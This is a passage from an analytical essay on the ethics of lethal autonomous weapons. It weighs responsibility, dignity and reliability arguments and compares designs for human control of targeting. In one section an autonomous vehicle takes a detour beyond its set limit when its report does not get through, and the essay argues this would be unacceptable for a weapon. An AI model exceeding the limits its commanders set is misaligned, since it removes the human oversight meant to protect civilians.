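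Simpler machines can malfunction too. The US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never used them in action. Sharkey (2012) reports one Army official's explanation that the gun had begun to move when it should not have. Sharkey also mentions a different explanation, so this anecdote doesn't establish a pattern.

Soldiers are unpredictable too, but critics' best argument that machines are worse is that all copies of a weapon share any flaw and so fail together, which is also the problem with certifying weapons in advance. Suppose about five soldiers in a force of 500 shoot the wrong person in any campaign, while 500 copies of a weapon make no mistakes in 99 campaigns out of 100, but in the other one meet conditions that make them all attack the wrong target. Both forces average five mistakes per campaign, but the machines will eventually make 500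 at once, and an army that had watched them through 50 campaigns would more likely than not have seen no sign of the flaw.

Armies can reduce this danger by limiting how far the weapon travels and how long it operates, introducing it in small numbers, and grounding every copy after an accident. They can also correct a fault in every copy overnight, which is not possible with a prejudice that 500 soldiers share. These measures are good, but they depend on the flaw appearing in a few weapons before it appears in all of them. If an army launches all 500 weapons in the same hour, it will discover the flaw too late.

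### Cheap weapons and accidental wars

Some practical objections would remain even if the machines became more accurate. A group of AI researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" (quoted in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*). In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh, Russell and Tegmark fear tiny, cheap robots that could kill thousands of people without anyone knowing who sent them.

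A warlord who wants to kill a thousand villagers with rifles needs dozens of willing men, some of whom may refuse, run away or testify against him later. Remotely piloted drones still require pilots, but autonomous weapons require only money and a few people to launch them. Better target recognition increases the danger of such massacres, because software that reliably recognizes a uniform could probably learn to recognize the clothing of an ethnic group.

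The Conversation article, a reply to the letter, argues that researchers should work on these weapons, partly to make them behave more ethically. That might improve the weapons of a law-abiding army, but the warlord would remove the safeguards. A stronger reply is that armed groups can already buy small drones and download image-recognition software, so a ban on states would not keep the technology from them. This is true of crude weapons, but a ban might still make reliable, mass-produced ones scarcer, since factories are easier to find than code and armed groups get many of their weapons from state arsenals. The proliferation argument therefore supports controls on making and selling small weapons that hunt people, but gives almost no reason to ban a warship's missile defences.

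Autonomous weapons could also start a fight that no government wants. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. The other country's drones fire back, shore batteries join in, and forty people die before a duty officer can intervene. Two human crews could start the same fight by mistake, but it would escalate more slowly, and either captain might hesitate. Testing cannot rule out such a fight between autonomous systems because the result depends on how the two countries' systems react to each other, and rivals do not share their software.

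Governments could make this less likely by keeping such weapons out of peacetime patrols or by programming them to fire only after being hit. Like Heyns's cautious ground robot, a drone can wait to be hit before it fires because it has no crew at risk. But someone has to choose that setting, and each side in the strait would suspect that the other had not.

Some worry that states will go to war more readily if robots spare their soldiers. According to an article in E-International Relations, robots probably would not make war riskless, since they would do nothing about an enemy's nuclear weapons. The article also argues that the legality of a killer robot depends on the context and the task, so a blanket ban is at first sight unjustified.

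That seems right if the argument for the ban is unreliability. A weapon too unreliable for use in a town may be reliable enough at sea, and a later version may be reliable enough for the town. Heyns partly answers this by arguing that some weapons, such as antipersonnel mines, deserve a ban because the risk of misuse is so high, even though a careful army could occasionally use them lawfully. Such a ban is based on how people behave when they have the weapon, so it could still be justified after many improvements to the weapon. But it depends on evidence about misuse, and its supporters ought to say what evidence would change their minds.

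### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's best-known argument does not depend on autonomous weapons making many mistakes. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument can be put like this:

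1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it chooses to do.
3. Neither can the officer who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.

It follows that an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also makes the practical argument that the laws of war would restrain very few people if courts had nobody to prosecute.

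The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. Or the weapon may have learned from experience and done something the programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be as unfair as blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An officer who orders a shell fired is responsible if it lands off target. Sparrow thinks an officer who sends an autonomous weapon is likewise responsible if the weapon is merely inaccurate, but not if it really chooses its own targets. In that case the officer's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it, and at some point the officer would be punished for a decision the officer didn't make.

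Sparrow thinks that locking up the machine, docking any wages it earned or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would only shift the harm to another being that matters morally. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that nobody can sensibly punish a machine. The dispute hardly matters for current weapons, which give no sign of being able to suffer.

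Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects advanced weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Simpson and Müller use the same example against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They think Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligence, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home.

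Some critics of the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody fully responsible for wrongful deaths accept that such gaps in responsibility can occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But an army that launches an autonomous weapon knows that the weapon may kill the wrong people, so these critics hold the army responsible. This reply is convincing, because an officer who offers the weapon's unpredictability as an excuse should be blamed for choosing to send it.

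Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility for what the weapon does along the military chain of command. This is realistic because armies already divide responsibility that way, but Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Consent makes the arrangement fairer to that person but does less for the relatives of the dead, who would see a volunteer punished rather than someone guilty.

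Autonomous weapons may pose a harder problem for criminal law than for ethics. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. A weapon has no criminal intent, so its actions may not count as crimes that the commander failed to address. Prosecutors would then have to show that he committed an offence himself, for example by launching the weapon recklessly. The legal scholar Neha Jain has surveyed the doctrines that might close this gap, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* reviews her arguments.

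Simpson and Müller think a smaller gap remains. An engineer may build a bridge to survive all but the worst flood in 300 years, and if that flood comes, the deaths are nobody's fault. Similarly, if a regulator allows a malaria drug that makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate, the company that knowingly sells it is responsible for that patient's hallucinations but not to blame for them.

A government could treat a weapon in the same way and accept, say, one mistaken attack in a thousand. After a mistake, the government would owe the family an explanation and compensation, but no one would be to blame. Simpson and Müller think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. That test is hard to meet because the farmer, unlike the patient who chose to take the drug and got some protection from malaria, did not choose to have the weapon overhead and may get nothing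 from it.

Sparrow's argument has little force against existing weapons, as he acknowledged. In 2007 he compared the autonomous weapons then in service to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he reserved his objection for machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that even this picture is incoherent, because a machine that made genuine decisions would be responsible for them. Children are a fair counterexample, since they make genuine decisions without being fully responsible, but no weapon that armies use today is much like a child.

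### Dignity

Heyns objects to fully autonomous weapons even if they kill only lawful targets. He draws partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that people have no authority to use lethal force without thinking about it, and that they cannot delegate an authority they do not have. On this view, if a machine makes the decision, nobody has thought about that particular death, so it is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing.

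Heyns compares autonomous targeting to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think such a penalty violates the right to life, because a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria will die, and no judge may consider the individual case. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The ruling relied partly on the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting down the plane might have saved people on the ground.

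Heyns also thinks the machine reduces its target to an object in need of destruction, a person who cannot plead for mercy or even hope for it. At present an attack must be lawful, and a person must also think it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could easily have shot down a damaged American bomber, but he escorted it to safety instead. An autonomous aircraft that used all the force the law allowed would have destroyed it.

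Stigler's story is moving, but it is an example only of someone being kinder than the law requires. Soldiers also shoot prisoners whom the law protects. A machine that reliably followed the law would do neither. Whether its enemies would be better off depends on which is more common, and nobody seems to have measured that.

A bigger problem for the dignity argument is that it also applies to accepted weapons. If a death without mercy or individual attention is an affront to dignity, so are deaths from artillery and mines. A soldier under artillery fire cannot plead with a gun crew fifteen kilometres away who have never seen him, and a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after anyone last thought about it.

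Renic and Schwarz reply that they object to how a weapon chooses its targets, not to what the explosion does to them. They argue that machines should not target people because a machine cannot recognise everything that makes a person liable to attack or not. Critics can also accept the conclusion about mines. Sparrow thinks antipersonnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, and most states have agreed to ban them.

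Few critics want to ban artillery, however, and they might defend it on the grounds that an officer decides which hill to shell and when. An officer could make the same decision about where and when to send an autonomous weapon. The difference then depends on how much ground the weapon covers, how long it searches and how much the officer knows about who is there. Heyns appears to agree, since he treats the choice of an empty area as a form of human control. If so, his argument rules out weapons that search for people to attack over a wide area and a long time, but it has little force against one that attacks any rocket launcher it finds on a single hill in the next ten minutes.

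Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offer another explanation of why being killed by a machine might be worse. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings. But soldiers have never explicitly agreed to any such terms. It is also unclear why the terms would cover an officer who fires a missile from 500 kilometres away but not one who launches an autonomous weapon, since both officers are human.

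Heyns admits that a ban could lead to deaths, possibly very many. He replies that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it would uncover a terrorist plot. The comparison with torture is inexact because an army may never torture a prisoner but may kill an enemy soldier, and the dispute is only over whether a person or a machine selects him.

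Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60. A ban would then respect the dignity of enemy soldiers and of the 60, but 40 more civilians would die. Heyns could reply that being alive is worth less without dignity, but probably few of the 40 would agree to die for the sake of dignity.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that no improvement in technology could answer and that would not also condemn driverless cars. They came up with two. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog essay on their work, reconstructs the first:

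1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtly people draw up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The first premise is weaker, as the essay points out, because a machine can learn from many examples without a programmer writing out the principles. This criticism was fair in 2015 and is stronger now that engineers build most image-recognition software this way. However, a machine that learns from examples has not necessarily learned morality.

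A machine without moral judgement might also do less harm than a person who has it. The essay imagines a soldier who fully understands when killing is justified but chooses the wrong target 20 percent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation. In the same example, a machine that understands nothing chooses the wrong target 5 percent of the time.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore rely on their other objection, that a combatant in a just war must act for the right reasons. A machine cannot do so, because it does not act for reasons at all. They ask readers to imagine a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly but is unmoved by the moral importance of what he does. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited thousands of such men as a matter of policy, even if their record was good.

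Garry Young replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) that soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons either, since some kill out of hatred or revenge. He would rather deploy a machine that cannot act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson also argues that the objection is unsound.

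Young seems to be right. The farmer by the truck has a very strong interest in not being killed by mistake and hardly any in his killer's motives. Motives matter when we judge the killer, and they may matter to what kind of army a country wants. But an officer who launches a machine has motives too, and it is not obvious why the machine also needs motives of its own.

The three philosophers present their objection as one serious reason against autonomous weapons, but say a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. An army that accepted their argument would therefore still have to find out how many mistakes its soldiers and its machines make.

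### Systematic killing

Arkin and Heller emphasise what frightened and furious soldiers do. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst atrocities were committed calmly. In the Second Boer War, British commanders organised sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara managed the war by statistics, chiefly the body count. Soldiers under pressure to raise it came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy.

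Renic and Schwarz explain this using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people's inhibitions against violence weaken. An authority approves the killing, so those who carry it out feel less responsible. The work becomes routine, so they think about procedures and stop noticing what the procedures are for. They also come to see the victims as members of a category.

Critics think autonomous weapons weaken moral restraints on violence. The software finds its targets by sorting people into patterns, and operators who do not understand how it works tend to trust it as an authority. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends the argument to moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral judgements to machines get worse at making them. This prediction about soldiers is plausible but would need to be tested.

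Renic and Schwarz deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They also report the philosopher Deane Baker's reply that these weapons carry out their users' intentions and so can stay within the law if those users do. Renic and Schwarz find this too idealised, because engineers not only program such weapons but also train them by trial and error.

The history is a problem for their view, because people did the killing in all of these cases. Soldiers collected the body counts. In the American drone programme, another of their examples, people watched the screens and decided whom to strike. In a footnote, they cite Larry Lewis's finding that close to half of the civilian casualties the United States caused in Afghanistan resulted from people misidentifying their targets. These cases are good evidence that a system with bad incentives can make decent people kill carelessly,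 but much weaker evidence that keeping a person in the system prevents it.

Opponents have a point that soldiers may catch a mistake in how targets are defined. Suppose headquarters orders soldiers to shoot any man digging beside a road at night, on the assumption that he is planting a bomb. After a week, some soldiers may notice that they are killing farmers who clear their ditches when it is cool, and one of them may refuse to continue or tell a reporter. An autonomous weapon with the same instruction would go on killing farmers until someone at headquarters checked.

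### When a person approves the target

Requiring an officer to approve the machine's proposal to attack the truck fully answers some of the objections but barely addresses others.

Heyns drops his objection if human control is meaningful. He thinks commanders may even have a duty to use such a system if it is more accurate. He can imagine people meeting his standard by writing the program and then having a real opportunity to override the machine, so he would accept some weapons that attack without anyone's approval. The British campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", is stricter. Its *War criminality* (2022) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and on those that target people directly rather than military vehicles.

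Requiring an officer's approval also answers the argument about right reasons, since an officer can act for the right reasons. It makes an accidental war less likely, because an exchange of fire across the strait can go no faster than the officers on each side can approve attacks. It does very little about proliferation, because an armed group that steals or copies the weapon can remove the request for approval with a small change to the software.

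How much an officer's review helps with the objections about accuracy depends on what he can see. If he has other intelligence about the truck, or knows that farmers in this valley move pipes in spring, he may catch a mistake. If he sees only the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score, he has nothing to check them against. An officer who receives fifty proposals to attack snow-covered tractors may well realise that the software is faulty, which would prevent the worst of the failures that identical machines share.

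Responsibility looks simpler when an officer has approved the attack. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid his problem about responsibility only for a while, because he expected armies to drop it under pressure from faster fighting and jammed radio links, especially once one country had done so. He also raised a version of the problem for people who still make the final decision. In some fighter aircraft, he wrote, software would interpret the radar and show the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. If the pilot destroys an aircraft because its icon was wrong, it is not clear that we can blame him. That probably depends on whether he had reason to doubt the icon and time to act on that doubt.

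Renic and Schwarz predict that an officer who merely supervises an autonomous weapon will defer to it. Most of their reasons would apply equally to an officer who has to press a button before the weapon attacks. In the magazine Tank, Schwarz makes this explicit about Israeli targeting software such as Lavender and Gospel. These systems are not autonomous weapons, but she thinks they push human agency to the margins in favour of speed and scale. Experiments and wartime records can help to show whether officers really defer in this way.

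## Designs for targeting shared between people and machines

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons. His article *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) calls the choice between humans and automation a false one. Machines are good at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people cope better with surprises and moral dilemmas. According to Sparrow and Henschke's reply to him, *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Scharre accepts that fully autonomous weapons may have some uses but expects a human-machine team to do better in most cases than a person or a machine alone.

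The image of a centaur, with a human head and torso on a horse's body, suggests that the person is in charge. It comes from "centaur chess", in which a person and a program play on the same side. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, used it to explain the Pentagon's plans for combining soldiers with robots. Centaur teams once played better chess than any person or program alone, but they no longer do. In *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast with Sparrow, Scharre said that chess programs are now so good that the human just gets in the way. Chess may be a poor guide to war, though, because most of the difficulty in targeting is identifying what is there, and a chess program never has to identify the pieces.

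Scharre wants to keep people involved mainly because machines are brittle. They follow their instructions even when the situation makes those instructions absurd, like an alarm clock set to p.m. by mistake. According to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*, he wants the human to be a fail-safe, a moral compass and an overseer. To act as a fail-safe, a person needs a working stop button and time to press it; to make moral judgments, they also need information about the target, such as who is inside a targeted farmhouse.

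*Conscientious Centaurs* quotes Scharre's hope of combining the precision of automation with the flexibility of human intelligence. Whether a team achieves this depends on how tasks are divided between the person and the machine. A badly designed team could just as easily combine human slowness with a machine's failure to notice anything odd.

One of his examples is C-RAM, an American system that has defended bases against rockets and mortar bombs since 2010. Its radar-controlled gun could find and destroy targets unaided, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of friendly fire.

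People usually judge such arrangements by whether they give humans meaningful control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four requirements that recur in definitions of the term:

- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make an informed decision.
- They can intervene, and have time to understand the situation before they do.
- The weapon behaves predictably, and engineers have tested it extensively.
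- Someone is accountable at every stage, from the weapon's design to its retirement.

The second requirement is the hardest to design for because the enemy partly determines how much time there is. The term is also contested. Russia told other governments in 2024 that the term only politicised their discussions, and the UN expert group on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

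### A machine searches and a person verifies

In the most familiar design, software scans drone footage, marks a truck behind a farmhouse as a probable rocket launcher and sends the target to an officer, who approves or rejects the attack. If the officer does nothing, the attack doesn't happen. Most decision-support systems work this way, as does C-RAM, though its operator has only seconds to decide.

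The officer needs something to check the software's label against. A cropped picture is not enough, because it shows him the same blurred tubes the software classified. A report from soldiers who watched the truck arrive would help much more.

Even a check by several experienced people can fail if an important fact doesn't reach the person who needs it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller in a nearby radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to be there, but nobody had told the controller in the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s. No software chose the target, but adding software would not have prevented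 the mistake unless it had passed on the permission.

The officer also cannot notice what the software filtered out, such as a family in the barn, unless he searches the footage himself, which the software was supposed to spare him from doing.

The number of proposals is another difficulty. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) suggest managing autonomous weapons with teams of human operators and AI "proxy operators". In principle, a proxy could examine every proposal and pass only the doubtful ones to the officer. But if engineers trained the proxy on the same pictures as the program that proposes targets, the two would probably share many mistakes, and the officer would never see the cases on which they wrongly agreed.

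### A person chooses the target and a machine completes the attack

The roles can also be reversed, so that an officer picks the truck and the weapon flies to it and hits it. Many drones in current wars use terminal guidance for the final approach.

Cummings's example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away. Analysts and lawyers may spend weeks on the target, and a senior official approves it. The missile then navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Cummings says it is much more accurate than a pilot, who may be tired, frightened and busy avoiding enemy missiles.

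In this design, a person sees the target when choosing it but may see nothing afterwards. Some weapons have a link that sends back pictures until impact, which gives an operator a short time to divert them. Without such a link, nobody can stop the attack after launch.

The most obvious failure is that a person chooses the wrong target and the weapon hits it accurately. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers did not catch the error.

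A subtler problem is that the person's choice can be vague. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes Sense and Destroy Armor, an artillery shell that American forces fired in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two smaller munitions on parachutes, and each of these scanned a circle roughly 150 metres across and fired at a vehicle it found there. The gunners had chosen a group of enemy vehicles, so the munition selected only which one to hit. That is little discretion if every vehicle in the circle is a tank, but it is more if one of them is a civilian vehicle, such as a school bus.

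Deveraux also describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk from the 1980s. The crew fired it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and the missile then used its own radar to search the area where the ship might have sailed. Scharre calls this the first operational fully autonomous weapon. In both cases people had some target in mind, but the weapons differed in how far they could search for it. So the longer and more widely a weapon searches, the less meaningful it is to say that a person chose the target.

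### A person decides and a machine can refuse

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose "minimally-just" AI. Their weapon would recognise certain protected people and objects, such as someone surrendering or an ambulance marked with a red cross, and would not attack them. People would still decide the much harder question of who is a lawful target. Arkin's ethical governor can also block attacks, but it would need a fuller description of the situation because it checks attacks against a wider set of legal rules.

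Suppose an officer has approved the attack on the truck. As the drone dives, its camera picks up a red crescent on the tarpaulin, and the drone turns away. The officer sees that the drone has aborted and, ideally, gets a picture showing why. The attack goes ahead only if the officer approves it and the machine does not abort it.

In 2014, a British commission on drones concluded that nobody could yet program autonomous ground weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article by the commission's chair, argues that AI can now do the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force, but asks whether it can also apply moral constraints. A minimally just weapon is much less ambitious than a machine with moral judgement, because it needs to apply only a few of those constraints, in cases where there is something visible to recognise.

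For the same reason, the veto would prevent only some mistakes. It would not protect a farmer whose irrigation pipes are mistaken for weapons, because farmers wear no protective emblem. The enemy could also paint red crosses on its rocket launchers, which is illegal but cheap. If that happened often, commanders would ask for a way to override the veto, and when rushed, they might start overriding it routinely. Officers might also approve doubtful attacks more readily because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, and the veto could then leave civilians no safer than before.

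Still, this design is attractive because, if the machine fails to recognise an ambulance, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the machine, provided the officer was just as careful. If the machine wrongly refuses to attack a launcher, the launcher escapes and can kill people, but an army can often attack it again.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a weapon system may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Peacekeepers might trust it more for that restraint, while an army fighting a tank battle might trust it less. Such a system would score poorly on tests that count only successful strikes.

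### People set limits before launch

In this design, people decide what the weapon may search for, where, and for how long. The weapon then finds and attacks targets within those limits. The officer sees maps and intelligence about the area before launch but may see nothing afterward, and cannot call the weapon back if the radio link fails.

Deveraux wants US policy to specify much more precisely what a commander must do before launching such a weapon. He groups his proposals under four headings.

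*Certification* covers operators, who would earn a formal qualification through study and simulated missions. One organisation would be in charge of their training.

*Authority* determines who may order the launch. A division headquarters might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could use less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving every decision for the most senior commanders, because that would make the weapons of little use in ordinary fighting.

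*Restrictions* include a checklist covering the weapon's flight paths, the areas where it may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Staff would also refine the list of permitted targets for each phase of an operation and explain why the situation called for an autonomous weapon.

*Accountability* means investigating unintended attacks and sharing the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one the US military keeps for aviation accidents.

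The time limit matters because vehicles can enter the search area while the weapon is searching. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 7 kilometres in ten minutes, so for a ten-minute search officers need to know what traffic is within about 7 kilometres of the search area. In an hour the truck covers 40 kilometres, so for an hour-long search they need to know about traffic in most of the district. The Pentagon faced this problem with an experimental munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition. It passed its tests, but officials never put it into service. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, says they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

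Deveraux's practical suggestions are better than his account of human control. He says a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He would define the loop so that no weapon could fall outside human control. A commander could not use this definition to decide which weapons to avoid, because every weapon would meet it, including a landmine, which people design and bury.

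He also hesitates over the restrictions that would protect civilians most. He suggests that policy could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. He accepts that allowing only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, could address the most pressing international concerns, but thinks it would make the weapons less useful. He would rather prohibit particular actions and leave the rest to commanders. That may be right for a desert battle, but allowing only easily recognised targets seems much safer in a farming valley.

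Cummings also wants most of the human effort to come before launch, but she is more concerned with certifying the machine. In her Technology and Society essay, she argues that last-minute supervision is often a poor form of control. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. A pilot releasing a bomb is also flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. Drone operators are physically safe, but they still have to absorb a lot of information quickly.

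Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification", which Heller adopted. Once senior officials have certified a target, the manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would. Heller requires only that it do as well as people. The weapon must also resist hacking and respond properly when the situation changes. She would also abolish American manufacturers' legal protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

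She thinks a Tomahawk passes this test when it attacks a fixed, well-mapped building. Weapons that look for moving or unexpected targets did not pass when she wrote. She illustrates this with an image classifier that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. Vehicles on a battlefield often end up on their sides.

A better average score would not solve this problem, because engineers also need to predict which unfamiliar scenes will cause the software to make errors. Cummings says engineers do not know how to do this for civilian systems such as driverless cars either. Until they can, certification can justify keeping many weapons out of service, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting those that pass.

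Cummings also argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would rule out existing missiles that make fewer mistakes than pilots. This argument works only because she counts the Tomahawk as autonomous. Under the usual definition it isn't, since people choose the building it strikes, and a ban could easily allow it.

### The required control varies with the mission

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini want rules that set the required level of human control according to the features of each mission, such as what the weapon attacks and where, rather than one level for every weapon. People would keep close control by default, and the rules would allow less only in agreed exceptions.

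A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles, far from any airline route, might need just a supervisor who can switch it off. A weapon searching for launchers in a farming valley would need an officer's approval for each target. An officer might have to find and choose a human target in a town without relying on a machine's suggestion. The supervisor or officer would see different information in each case, and whether he could stop the attack would also differ.

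This design is a way of choosing among the other four, and it is probably the most sensible of the five. The town and the ship need different rules, because a rule strict enough to protect farmers in the town would get the ship sunk.

The difficulty is deciding which rule applies. Cummings's distinction between high and low uncertainty is a reasonable start, because analysts know much more about a fixed building they have studied for weeks than about a truck that appeared five minutes ago. But the applicable rule can change during a mission, as when a weapon takes off to attack an isolated radar and arrives to find refugees camped beside it. Someone has to notice that the stricter rule now applies, so even a loosely controlled weapon needs some way to receive new orders or abort the attack.

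Commanders will also be tempted to classify missions as ones that require less certainty. Deveraux says that an army needs less certainty about its targets when the enemy is overrunning a position than when it plans an attack near civilians. Armies fight this way with any weapon, and soldiers about to die can't be expected to wait for perfect information. But people are also most frightened and most likely to be wrong at these moments, so it would help to agree on narrow, written exceptions in peacetime.

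### Commanders and handlers

In one of two 2026 proposals that rethink the human role, Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that close control wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Machines could instead be directed through mission command, which Western armies already use with people. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of a mission and the acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

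Their worked example is about saving a life. A soldier needs urgent surgery, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and a commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route from the three the vehicle offers, and tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he finds out.

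Hepworth and colleagues consider this good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting might have killed the patient. The equivalent for a weapon would be to attack outside its permitted area because nobody had answered the radio. Deveraux reports that under US policy, an autonomous weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits must get new instructions from a person. If it can't, it must return to base or destroy itself. So the idea could apply to targeting only without its most distinctive feature, the freedom to exceed its limits for the sake of the mission.

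The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this point, that a commander and a machine cannot have the mutual trust on which mission command normally relies. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant also knows beforehand that he may have to defend himself in court if he exceeds his orders. Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the unit as a whole, which again raises Heyns's worry that making everyone responsible in effect makes no one responsible.

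Devitt's earlier version of meaningful human command seems safer for weapons. It borrows from the written instructions patients leave about their future medical care. People would specify in advance which well-defined actions the machine may take in various situations, so that it does not have to infer what they would have wanted.

Wood compares AI systems to military dogs. A dog handler cannot see inside the dog's mind, but he has trained with it, knows what excites it and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood thinks opaque AI should have a handler too. The handler would be present while engineers train the system, study its mistakes and try hard to trick it. In the field, he would have to halt a strike if he thought it too dangerous for civilians, and he would answer for what the system did. After a failure, he would help find the cause.

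This would be an improvement on giving an officer a finished product and a two-day course. Someone who had watched the software mistake snow-covered tractors for launchers would know to be careful with it when there is snow on the ground. It also does more to narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap than most proposals, because the handler accepts responsibility for a system he has had a fair chance to understand.

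The weak point is Wood's reliance on gut feelings. People can learn to read fear and excitement in a dog, but a classifier may give no outward sign that it is about to fail. A software update could also change its behaviour overnight, making some of the handler's experience out of date. Wood recognises that networked machines can spread one mistake across many weapons, which a dog cannot do.

Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He suggests that a handler could keep the same AI program while the army treats the drones that carry it as expendable. That might keep the handler from risking his life for a drone, but it wouldn't make him quicker to admit the program's mistakes. Before relying on familiarity, armies should test whether it makes people better at catching a machine's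 errors or more inclined to excuse them.

### Which designs count as full autonomy

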